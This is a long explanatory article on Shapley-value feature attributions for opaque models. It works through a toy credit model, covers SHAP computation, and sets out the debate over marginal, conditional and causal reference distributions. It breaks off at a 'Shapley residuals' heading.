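# Shapley values and other feature attributions for black-box models, and the attempts to make them sensitive to context

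## What a Shapley value says about a prediction

Banks, hospitals and insurers use statistical models that turn facts about a person into a score, such as the probability of repaying a loan or of falling ill. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a program fits the model to past cases. The result may combine thousands of small decision rules or millions of numerical weights. An analyst can print out every weight and still not know why one applicant scored 40 and another 90. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. They also use these terms for a model that its owner keeps secret, because outsiders can only supply inputs and observe the output.

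Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to account for a finished model's predictions without altering the model. Its most common product is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number meant to express how much it contributed to one prediction. For tabular data, the usual choice is the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory that Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call the de facto standard in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Analysts mostly compute it with SHAP, the family of methods and software that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

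Consider a credit model with only two features, income and savings, each either low or high. The model scores applicants out of 100, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 60. It has 100 past applicants on file.

| Income | Savings | Score | Past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 20 | 40 |
| high | low | 50 | 10 |
| low | high | 40 | 10 |
| high | high | 90 | 40 |

The average score of the past applicants is 53. A new applicant with low income and high savings scores 40, and the bank refuses the loan. The model fits in four rows, so a reader can check any explanation against the whole model.

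### Ways of explaining one prediction

Some methods approximate the model near the case in question. If the output varies smoothly with the inputs, the simplest approximation is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The credit model equals 20 + 30*i* + 20*s* + 20*is*, where *i* and *s* are 1 for high and 0 for low. If *i* and *s* could also take values in between, the gradient for the refused applicant (*i* = 0, *s* = 1) would be 50 for income and 20 for savings. These slopes at one point don't explain why the applicant scored below the average.

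LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, works without gradients. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, the method makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off, for instance by deleting words from a text or replacing an image patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and penalising complexity. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The user has to choose how to measure closeness and how heavily to penalise complexity, and LIME's own settings for both are rules of thumb.

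Integrated Gradients answers a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be flat at the case itself even though the feature mattered a great deal on the way there. The user picks a baseline *x′*, such as an all-black image, and the method adds up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the case *x*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give the straight line as the standard path, so that feature *i* receives

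$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. The method needs gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

The Shapley method starts with every feature unknown, makes the features known one at a time, and records how much the model's average output changes at each step. The change from revealing a feature can depend on which features are already known, so the method averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. It requires neither gradients nor a linear approximation.

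A counterfactual explanation is a case similar to the one being explained that receives a different prediction. For example, the refused applicant would have scored 90 with the same savings and a high income, and the bank would have approved the loan. Unlike Shapley values, a counterfactual does not split the prediction into contributions that add up, and it makes sense only once someone specifies which other outcome they have in mind.

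### The formula and its axioms

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how much of the joint winnings each player should get in a game where players gain by working together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his answer as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. One of his examples is a market in gloves. Suppose that two people own a right glove each and a third owns a left glove. A pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove for nothing. The three enter a room in random order, and each person gets credit for whatever their arrival adds to the value of the gloves in the room. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar unless they enter first, so they add it in four of the six possible orders. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only when they enter second, right after the owner of the left glove,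 which happens in one of the six orders. The values are therefore two thirds of a dollar for the owner of the left glove and one sixth of a dollar for each owner of a right glove.

For a prediction, the features take the place of the players. Let *N* be the set of all *d* features. A coalition *S* is a subset of them whose actual values count as known while something else fills in the rest. The value function *v* gives each coalition a score, usually the model's average output when only those features are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

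$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that feature *i* makes when it joins the coalition *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all *d*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the formula averages the change *i* makes over random arrival orders, as in the glove market.

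Four axioms single out this formula:

- Completeness, also called efficiency: the attributions account for the whole gap between the prediction and the average prediction. In symbols, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions. In symbols, $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same amount. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every *S* that contains neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
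- Zero for a feature with no effect: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every *S*, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.

Shapley used three axioms. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom requires that if nobody outside a group of players adds anything, the group's members share the entire winnings among themselves. The rule that players with no effect receive nothing follows from this axiom.

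People trust Shapley values over rival attributions mainly because of the uniqueness theorem, but the theorem only concerns how to divide a given *v*. Most models need a value for every feature, so their output "when only those features are known" has no built-in meaning. Someone must first define it, and the axioms do not determine which definition to use.

### From games to predictions

Economists and statisticians had used Shapley's formula for decades before anyone used it to explain individual predictions. Shapley regression values, a method from 2001, applied the formula to linear models with correlated inputs, but required refitting the model for every subset of features. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used it to explain single predictions of any classifier without refitting.

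Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix a fault in the earlier general methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. The logical expression "1 OR 1" is true, and it stays true if either 1 is hidden, so both inputs seem irrelevant and neither gets credit for the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider every coalition of inputs instead. With both inputs unknown, the expression is true in three cases out of four; with either one known to be 1, it is certainly true. Whichever input is revealed first is credited with the remaining quarter, so averaging over the two orders gives each input one eighth.

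They also had to choose how to fill in an unknown feature, and they drew its value uniformly from all its possible values, common or rare. Most later work draws from actual cases instead. The distribution that supplies the unknown values is called the reference distribution, and it determines what the prediction is compared with.

A forerunner of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), aimed to extend this approach to cover and justify other methods. Lundberg and Lee then made the full argument. They define a class of explanations that add a base value and one term for each feature that is present, and they show that six existing methods, including LIME, belong to it. They want explanations in this class to have three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's output, and missingness requires an absent feature to receive an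 attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its attribution is not smaller in the second. Using a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, they conclude that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings therefore violates local accuracy, consistency, or both.

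That gave practitioners a reason to prefer one method among many, and free software to run it. Lundberg and Lee define the value function by drawing unknown features from cases that share the known values. For computation, though, they mostly assume that the features are independent, so they draw the unknown ones without regard to the known ones. This simpler rule is called the marginal reference.

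### The refused application

The marginal reference gives four coalition values for the refused applicant. When nothing is known, the value is the average score of all past applicants, 53. When only the low income is known, savings are drawn from all past applicants, half of whom have high savings, so the value is halfway between 20 and 40, which is 30. When only the high savings are known, income is drawn from the same pool, half of whom have high income, so the value is halfway between 40 and 90, which is 65. When both are known, the value is the applicant's own score, 40.

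| Order in which the features become known | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| income, then savings | 30 − 53 = −23 | 40 − 30 = +10 |
| savings, then income | 40 − 65 = −25 | 65 − 53 = +12 |
| average | −24 | +11 |

Income gets −24 and savings get +11. The sum is −13, which is 40 − 53, as completeness requires.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give another route to the same numbers. On its own, the low income moves the average by −23, and the high savings move it by +12. Together they move it by −13, although their separate effects sum to −11. The remaining −2 comes from their interaction, and the Shapley value splits it evenly, −1 to each feature. The joint effect is small here, but where it is large, a user who sees only the final list cannot tell how much of a number came from the feature itself and how much from its half of the joint effect.

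The "−24" means that replacing the income of a randomly chosen past applicant with this applicant's low income lowers the model's score by 24 points on average. This average gives equal weight to the case in which savings are also random and the case in which they are fixed at high.

A high income would have added 50 points to this applicant's score, even though the attribution for low income is −24. That attribution also varies between applicants, and is −19 for one whose savings are also low. The two attributions divide up the 13 points between this applicant's score and the average, whereas the applicant probably cares about the 20 points between 40 and the approval mark of 60. The calculation does not use the approval mark, so the attributions do not explain the refusal itself. If the bank lowered the mark to 35, the same applicant would get the loan with exactly the same attributions.

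The value of −24 describes the model, not the world outside it. It would be the same even if income had no bearing on whether people repay, as long as the model used income in the same way. Sarpong and Commey identify mistaking attributions for causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

A value of zero can also be misread. The axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect gets zero, but a feature that has an effect can get zero too. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value reduces to $w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average, so a feature gets zero whenever the person's value for it is average, however large its weight.

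### How software computes the values

Each feature is either known or unknown, so two features make four coalitions and *d* features make 2^*d*. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions, twenty make just over a million, and thirty make more than a billion. To compute each coalition's value, the software fills in the unknown features from background data, a finite sample of cases that represents the reference distribution, then runs the model once for each background case and averages the results. With 100 background cases and twenty features, an exact answer for one applicant takes about 105 million runs of the model. Even with ten features, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions of a credit model, using 100 background cases and up to 1,024 coalitions.

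The direct way around this is to sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a random order of the features and a random case, then replace the case's values with the applicant's for every feature that comes before feature *i* in that order. They run the model twice, once with the applicant's value of *i* and once with the random case's value. The difference between the two outputs is one observation, and the mean of many observations approaches the Shapley value. For outputs between 0 and 1, they calculate that about 65,000 observations per feature are enough, in the worst case, to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. In their tests, about a thousand gave a reasonably low error. The work still grows with the number of features, and on a heart-rhythm data set with 279 of them, explaining a single prediction from one model took more than an hour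 on a laptop of the time.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator of Lundberg and Lee, finds all the values at once by regression. It looks for the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ whose sums come closest to the coalition values, in the sense of weighted least squares, and a coalition of size |*S*| has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

The empty and full coalitions would have infinite weight, so in practice the solution must match them exactly. With these weights, the regression returns the Shapley values. In the credit example, the single-feature coalitions give −23 and +12, but the total must be −13, so the least-squares solution subtracts one point from each, giving −24 and +11 again. The method can run the model fewer times by leaving coalitions out. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, so the software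 can sample mostly very small and very large coalitions and run the regression on those. Lundberg and Lee report that this takes fewer runs of the model than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, based on tests of two decision trees with one input explained for each.

TreeSHAP is faster still, but it works only for decision trees and models built from many trees, which are very common in credit scoring. A tree tests only a few features on the path to any one end point. Coalitions that agree on those features have the same effect there, so the algorithm counts them together instead of running the model on each. The result is exact for the value function the algorithm uses, and the computing time no longer doubles with each added feature.

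Some firms need attributions within milliseconds, while a payment is still going through. They can train a second model that takes a case and returns its attributions directly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for fraud detection and other risk data. They trained theirs to minimise KernelSHAP's regression error averaged over many cases, with completeness built in, so that all the slow computation happens in advance. When they replaced unknown features with zeros, the trained model and a long KernelSHAP run ranked the same feature as most influential about 90% of the time.

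Sampling also introduces errors, and Hwang and colleagues found that two runs on the same prediction can rank different features highest. More computation can reduce the error in the estimate of −24, but it cannot change what that number measures.

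## How the choice of comparison changes a Shapley value

The figure of −24 for income in the refused application depends on the rule for filling in an unknown feature. The calculation drew the feature's value from all past applicants, but other rules satisfy the same four axioms and give different numbers. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) demonstrates this with two models simple enough that a reader can see what each input does.

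Two models recommend whom a moving company should hire, based on whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. One recommends every man, regardless of lifting ability. The other recommends only men who lift well. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Both models give a man who lifts well the top score of 1, and Merrick and Taly calculated his exact Shapley values under four rules.

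| Rule for an unknown feature | Model that hires all men | Model that hires men who lift well |
|---|---|---|
| Draw it from applicants who share the known values | male 0.05, lifting 0.05 | male 0.028, lifting 0.472 |
| Draw it from all applicants | male 0.10, lifting 0 | male 0.05, lifting 0.45 |
| Draw each unknown feature separately from all applicants | male 0.10, lifting 0 | male 0.075, lifting 0.475 |
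| Draw it uniformly from all possible values | male 0.50, lifting 0 | male 0.375, lifting 0.375 |

The rule in the top row gives sex and lifting equal credit in a model that never uses lifting. Someone checking the company for sex discrimination would conclude that lifting mattered as much as sex. In the model that hires men who lift well, the two inputs play the same role and this man has a 1 for both, but only the uniform rule gives them equal credit.

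Neither result violates the axioms, because the axioms concern the value function *v* rather than the model *f*. For the model that hires all men, the average score rises from 0.9 to 1 once an applicant is known to lift well, because everyone in this pool who lifts well is a man. Lifting therefore affects *v* but not *f*, so the axiom about features with no effect does not apply to it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. The result gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen a value function, and Merrick and Taly found that the value functions of existing methods differ only in their reference distribution.

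Sundararajan and Najmi also object that two features with equal values can receive unequal attributions even when the model simply adds them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, don't regard this as a fault. The attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and a value far from its own average does more to cause that difference than a value close to it. Their answer is convincing if you want a comparison with the average, but it doesn't settle which average to use.

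### Marginal, conditional and causal references

With $x_S$ for the known values of the case and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features, the value function is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Three distributions for $X_{\bar S}$ are in common use:

- The marginal reference, which gave −24 and +11, is $P(X_{\bar S})$.
- The conditional reference is $P(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$. The unknown features come from cases that share the known values.
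- The causal reference is $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))$. The unknown features take the values they would have if someone set the known ones by intervention.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the symbol *do* to distinguish setting a feature from observing it. If the bank observes that an applicant has a low income, low savings become more likely, whatever the reason for the link. But lowering the applicant's income changes their savings only if income affects savings. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) based attributions on this distinction.

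In the bank's records, 40 of the 50 applicants with low income also have low savings, and 40 of the 50 with high savings also have high income. The conditional reference reflects this link. When only the low income is known, the value is the average score of the low earners, (40 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 50 = 24, compared with 30 under the marginal reference. When only the high savings are known, the value is (10 × 40 + 40 × 90) / 50 = 80, compared with 65.

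For the causal reference, an analyst also has to specify why income and savings are linked. Suppose income causes savings and nothing else connects them. Setting income to low then produces the savings of low earners, so the value is 24, as under the conditional reference. Setting savings to high does not change income, so the value is 65, as under the marginal reference.

| Reference | Value, low income known | Value, high savings known | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
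|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 30 | 65 | −24 | +11 |
| conditional | 24 | 80 | −34.5 | +21.5 |
| causal, if income causes savings | 24 | 65 | −27 | +14 |

Every pair sums to −13, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. Every row uses the same model, applicant and 100 past applicants.

Heskes and colleagues split each causal attribution into a direct and an indirect part. If income becomes known before savings, the average score falls by 29 points, from 53 to 24. Low income with savings unchanged accounts for 23 of those points, and the lower savings that follow from low income account for the other 6. If savings are already known, income has only a direct effect, −25. Averaging the two orders splits income's causal attribution of −27 into −24 direct and −3 indirect. The marginal attribution is also −24 because, as Heskes and colleagues point out, marginal attributions can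 never include indirect effects.

Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that would produce identical data, so one cannot tell from the data which is true. Conditional attributions are the same for all four, but causal attributions can differ. If savings caused income, for instance through interest, the refused applicant would get −31.5 for income and +18.5 for savings. If a third factor such as age raised both, setting one would not change the other, and the causal attributions would equal the marginal ones. If income and savings influenced each other, Heskes and colleagues would use the conditional distribution, which gives −34.5 and +21.5.

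A full causal model is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues only require the analyst to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say for each group whether its members share a common cause or affect one another. Errors in these judgements carry over to the attributions.

### Letting causes go first

Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed a different way to use causal knowledge, called asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which causes become known before their effects. If income causes savings in the credit example, only the order with income first remains. With the conditional reference, the low income moves the value from 53 to 24 and the high savings then move it from 24 to 40, so the attributions are −29 and +16. Income's attribution includes all of its effect through savings. The method gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other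 three.

Heskes and colleagues compared the approaches on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal attributions were nearly the same for both days, with almost all the weight on temperature. Asymmetric attributions put most of the weight on the season, which affects the weather. Causal attributions gave weight to both temperature and season, and differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, citing psychological work on how people judge causes, but they leave it to user studies to test whether practitioners agree.

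Asymmetric Shapley values can also change abruptly. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. Now suppose an analyst places one input before the other in the causal order, even though it has no effect on the other. The data and the model stay the same, but the earlier input now gets 0 and the later one gets 1/2. Causal Shapley values do not change in this case, which makes them safer when the analyst is unsure of the causal graph.

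### Impossible combinations and unused features

The marginal reference mixes the values of one case with those of another, and some of the combinations could not exist. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. Aas, Jullum and Løland, as summarised by Heskes and colleagues, argue that marginal attributions can be wrong when features are strongly correlated. They estimate the conditional distribution instead. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) reports that Frye and colleagues also warn against inputs that the structure of the data rules out. A model's output for such inputs may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing like them, yet the marginal reference averages that output into the explanation.

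Janzing and colleagues reply that conditioning gives credit to features the model never uses. In their example, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. The conditional reference splits the credit equally between them, while the marginal reference gives all of it to the first.

The same thing would happen at the bank if it switched to a model that ignores income and gives 30 points for low savings and 70 for high savings. The average score would be 50, and the applicant with low income and high savings would score 70. Marginal attributions would be 0 for income and +20 for savings. Conditional attributions would be −6 and +26, because most low earners have low savings, so knowing only that an applicant has a low income lowers the expected score from 50 to 38.

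Janzing and colleagues back up the example with a causal argument of their own. They separate a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the real world a change in income may affect savings, but anyone can type a different income into the model and leave the savings field alone. If the question is how the model's inputs produce its output, then that is the relevant intervention, and it leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution:

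$$\mathrm{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathrm{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The average on the right uses the marginal reference. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were mistaken to define SHAP with the conditional reference, and the marginal reference, which they adopted as a convenient approximation, was the right method. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, as Aas and colleagues had done.

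Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a fitted model. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients, using a procedure that sets weak coefficients to zero. The procedure removed seven features from the model, but the conditional reference still gave them nonzero attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi also identified a practical difficulty with conditioning on the training data. If nobody else in the data shares a patient's exact blood pressure, then knowing the blood pressure singles out that patient, and the expected prediction becomes the model's prediction for that patient. If all of the patient's values are unique, whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference from the average, so every feature gets an equal share when averaged over all orders. Adding a little noise to the diabetes data would therefore make all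 ten of a patient's attributions identical. An analyst can avoid this by treating nearby values as equal, but they found that the attributions then change with the definition of "nearby".

The title of Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, sums up the disagreement. Both sides have valid examples, but neither refutes the other because they want different things from an attribution. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex would hope to see a marginal attribution of zero for every applicant and every choice of background data. A conditional attribution could raise a false alarm. If the auditor instead asks whether women receive lower scores than men by any route, a marginal attribution of zero is no reassurance, since the model may use an occupation or a shopping habit that is correlated with sex.

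Watson agrees, writing that each reference "is the right answer to a different question". He recommends the marginal reference for finding out what a model has learned, the conditional reference when impossible inputs would cause trouble and the causal relations are unknown, and the causal reference for planning actions in the world. The choice also affects how much an analyst must assume. The marginal reference needs only a sample of cases, the conditional reference requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and the causal reference requires a view about what causes what.

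The word "interventional" has two meanings in this literature. Janzing and colleagues use it for an intervention on the model's inputs, which gives the marginal reference. The SHAP software for tree models adopted this usage, and Sarpong and Commey follow it. Watson uses it for an intervention in the world, which gives the causal reference. Heskes and colleagues chose the name "causal" because others were already using "interventional" for the marginal reference. Readers who see "interventional SHAP" in a paper have to check the formula to know which reference it uses.

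### References for databases, causal graphs, words and video

Researchers have recently tried to avoid impossible inputs without estimating a full conditional distribution. Lee and colleagues do this for data from relational databases, which store facts in linked tables. Before training a model, analysts usually merge the tables into one and lose the rules that connected the columns. In one of their examples, a 35-year-old applicant is refused a loan, and the table has columns for age and life stage (young, middle or older). Ordinary KernelSHAP fills in a missing life stage from other applicants, so it runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". It gives life stage the highest attribution, +0.2299.

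RelShap, the method of Lee and colleagues, extracts rules from the database's structure, from the query that merged the tables and from the data themselves. In this example it finds that each age belongs to exactly one life stage, so it fills in "middle" whenever age is known to be 35. The attribution for life stage falls to exactly zero, and age becomes the top feature. Lee and colleagues computed both sets of values over all coalitions and all background cases, so neither set contains sampling error. The method also saves time because the coalitions "age" and "age and life stage" must have the same value, which the software needs to compute only once.

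Whether RelShap's zero for life stage is an improvement depends on the question. The marginal reference gives nothing to a feature that the model ignores, so the +0.2299 means that this model does use life stage. RelShap still gives it zero, which is the reverse of the fault that Janzing and colleagues found in conditioning. An applicant can't change life stage without changing age, so a single entry for age may be clearer for them. But the zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know which columns the model uses.

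RelShap also has a stricter setting that traces each row back to the original tables. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so age alone determines that person's employment and total transactions. The value jumps to the final prediction as soon as age is known, the same problem Sundararajan and Najmi described for unique values.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, start from a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to whatever it affects directly. They criticize all the earlier approaches. In their view, the marginal reference misses indirect effects, and the conditional reference gives an effect credit that belongs to its cause, because high savings make a high income more likely even if savings don't influence income. Causal Shapley values can set an effect to its observed value without also setting its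 cause, and Sun and colleagues consider this incoherent when the effect might not have had that value otherwise. Asymmetric values always reveal the cause first, so they never credit the cause for what it adds when the effect is already known.

Their own method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows, rather than the features, as the players. If income causes savings, the credit model has three arrows: from income to the score, from income to savings, and from savings to the score. The arrow from income to savings must be added before the arrow from savings to the score. The arrow from income to the score can be added at any point, so income can also get credit for its direct effect in combination with savings. Sun and colleagues state four properties that an attribution on a causal graph should have and prove that only DAG-SHAP satisfies all four. As with the original axioms, the proof determines how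 to divide the credit once someone has supplied the graph.

For text, images and video there is often no obvious pool of replacement values, so the analyst has to decide what counts as an absent word or picture. Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero input, a blurred image and a paraphrased sentence among the options. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a feature, and removed frames by setting all their pixels to zero and words by replacing them with blank space. Single frames contributed consistently less than single pieces of text. But a black frame is still an input and may itself affect the model's answer, so a frame's attribution measures its effect relative to a black frame. Using blurred frames or frames from other videos instead could change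 the contributions.

### Why everyone gets the same answer

Standard SHAP takes a model, an input and background data, but not the question that someone wants answered. The refused applicant might ask why the bank approved others, how to get a loan next year, or whether other people on a low income fare any better. A lawyer, a regulator or the bank's engineer might ask something else about the same decision. With the marginal reference and the usual background data, they all get −24 for income and +11 for savings.

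Watson argues that SHAP ignores what philosophers and social scientists have long accepted, that a good explanation depends on who asks for it and why. He imagines two people with identical records who both receive disappointing credit scores. Each could improve the score with one more unit of education or savings, and either would take the same time and money. One wants to return to school and the other wants to save more. An explanation that helps one is less useful to the other, but SHAP gives both the same feature attributions.

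How useful an explanation is depends on what its user already believes, as well as what they want. In another of Watson's examples, two laboratories plan expensive experiments to test an algorithm's predictions about genes. One laboratory already knows from unpublished results that a certain set of pathways is probably a dead end. An explanation that concentrates on those pathways might be worthless to that laboratory but help the other.

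Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* by comparing Shapley-based explanations with established accounts of what people expect from an explanation. They found that the game-theoretic setup does not match the uses proposed for it, and they advise against using these explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

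Merrick and Taly's remedy keeps the formula but has the person who asks for the explanation choose the reference distribution deliberately. They base this on the finding in psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and that what counts as normal depends on the person and the situation. For example, a student who wants to know why an essay received a B+ should see it compared with essays that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the essays.

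They also proved a result that makes the choice easier to understand. For any reference that does not depend on which features are known, the attribution is the average of the attributions from comparisons with single cases:

$$\phi(v_{\mathcal D}) = \mathrm{E}_{r \sim \mathcal D}\bigl[\phi(v_r)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the reference distribution and $v_r$ is the value function that takes every unknown feature from one reference case *r*. This describes the marginal reference but not the conditional one. The bank has four kinds of past applicant, so the −24 and the +11 break down into four comparisons.

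| Past applicant used for comparison | Number | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| low income, low savings | 40 | 0 | +20 |
| high income, low savings | 10 | −40 | +30 |
| low income, high savings | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| high income, high savings | 40 | −50 | 0 |
| average over all 100 | 100 | −24 | +11 |

Each comparison with one other person gives income an attribution of either zero or at least 40 points below zero, depending on that person's income, so none gives a value near −24.

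The bank would approve only the past applicants with high income and high savings. If the refused applicant asks "Why was I refused when they were approved?", the comparison should include only those 40 people. The attributions are then −50 for income and 0 for savings, which sum to 40 − 90. Savings get 0 because the applicant's savings are as high as those of the approved applicants. The +11 for savings in the standard answer came from comparisons with people who had low savings, and those comparisons are irrelevant to this question.

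If the applicant asks "How do I compare with other people on a low income?", the comparison should include only the 50 low earners, whose average score is 24. Income then gets 0, because everyone in the comparison has the same income, and savings get +16. The applicant scores well for a low earner but badly for someone who wants a loan. Both answers are correct, and they use the same model, formula and marginal way of mixing cases.

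Merrick and Taly tried this on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lending company. The model predicts the risk that a borrower will default, and it predicted a risk of 0.28 for a high-income borrower, high enough for rejection. When this borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income all received 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, recent accounts still received the largest attribution, 0.11, but credit score and income now received 0.02 each and the debt ratio 0.03.

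Averaging over a mixed reference group can hide larger effects. In a second model, which predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, Merrick and Taly examined a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction. Education received −0.01 when this person was compared with everyone. Merrick and Taly then grouped the reference cases by the attributions each case produced. Education received +0.08 against a group containing 28% of the cases and −0.47 against another containing 2%. In a third model, which predicts hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day received only 3 out of a prediction of 210, although it had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases. Its positive and negative values mostly cancelled out in the average.

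An unsuitable reference can also make a feature appear to have an effect. When Merrick and Taly drew the reference values for the income model uniformly from all possible values, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and hardly any other feature mattered. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but uniform sampling compared this person with imaginary people who nearly all had some.

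Whoever chooses the reference can influence which features appear important. A bank could draw attention away from income by reporting only the comparison with low earners, where income gets 0, and every number it reported would be correct. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the reference along with the attributions. A refused applicant needs that information at least as much as a reader of a research paper does.

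An explicit comparison captures which alternative outcome someone has in mind, but not what that person knows, wants or can change. Watson's two credit applicants could both ask to be compared with people who have better scores and would still receive identical attributions. He therefore lets a user's beliefs and preferences help select the comparison cases, and calls the set that fits the user's question the relevant subspace.

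## What is lost when a model's behaviour is summarised

A user who has chosen a comparison still needs results short enough to read. With ten features, the Shapley formula reduces 1,024 coalition values to ten attributions. Counterfactual explanations can instead be too long, because a program may return hundreds of similar cases with a better outcome and leave the user to find a pattern in them.

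### Different behaviour, same attributions

Game theorists call a value function a game. In both of the games below, two features together raise a score from 0 to 10.

| Features known | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 5 | 0 |
| second only | 5 | 0 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

The Shapley values are 5 and 5 in each. In the first game a feature adds 5 points whether or not the other is known. In the second, neither adds anything without the other. An interaction term separates the two games:

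$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

When *S* is empty, the term is 0 in the first game and 10 in the second. It is positive when two features add more together than separately, and negative when they partly duplicate each other. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of latitude and longitude, which identify a location only when combined.

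The same calculation on the credit model's four scores gives 90 − 50 − 40 + 20 = 20. High savings add 20 points for a low earner and 40 for a high earner, so the interaction is 20 points. The refused applicant's coalition values give 40 − 30 − 65 + 53 = −2, which is the joint effect that the Shapley formula split evenly between income and savings. Unlike the 20, which depends only on the model, the −2 also depends on the applicant and the reference.

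Interactions can cancel an attribution altogether. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, imagine an admissions rule that uses only gender *g* and department *d*, each coded as 1 or −1:

$$f(g,d) = g + d - 2gd.$$

Applicants who score above 0 are admitted. A woman (*g* = 1) who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, but a man with the same application scores 2 and is admitted. If gender and department are independent and each averages zero, revealing her gender first raises the expected score by 1, and revealing it second lowers the score by 1. The attribution to her gender is the average of these two changes, which is 0, although her gender decided the outcome.

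### Shapley residuals

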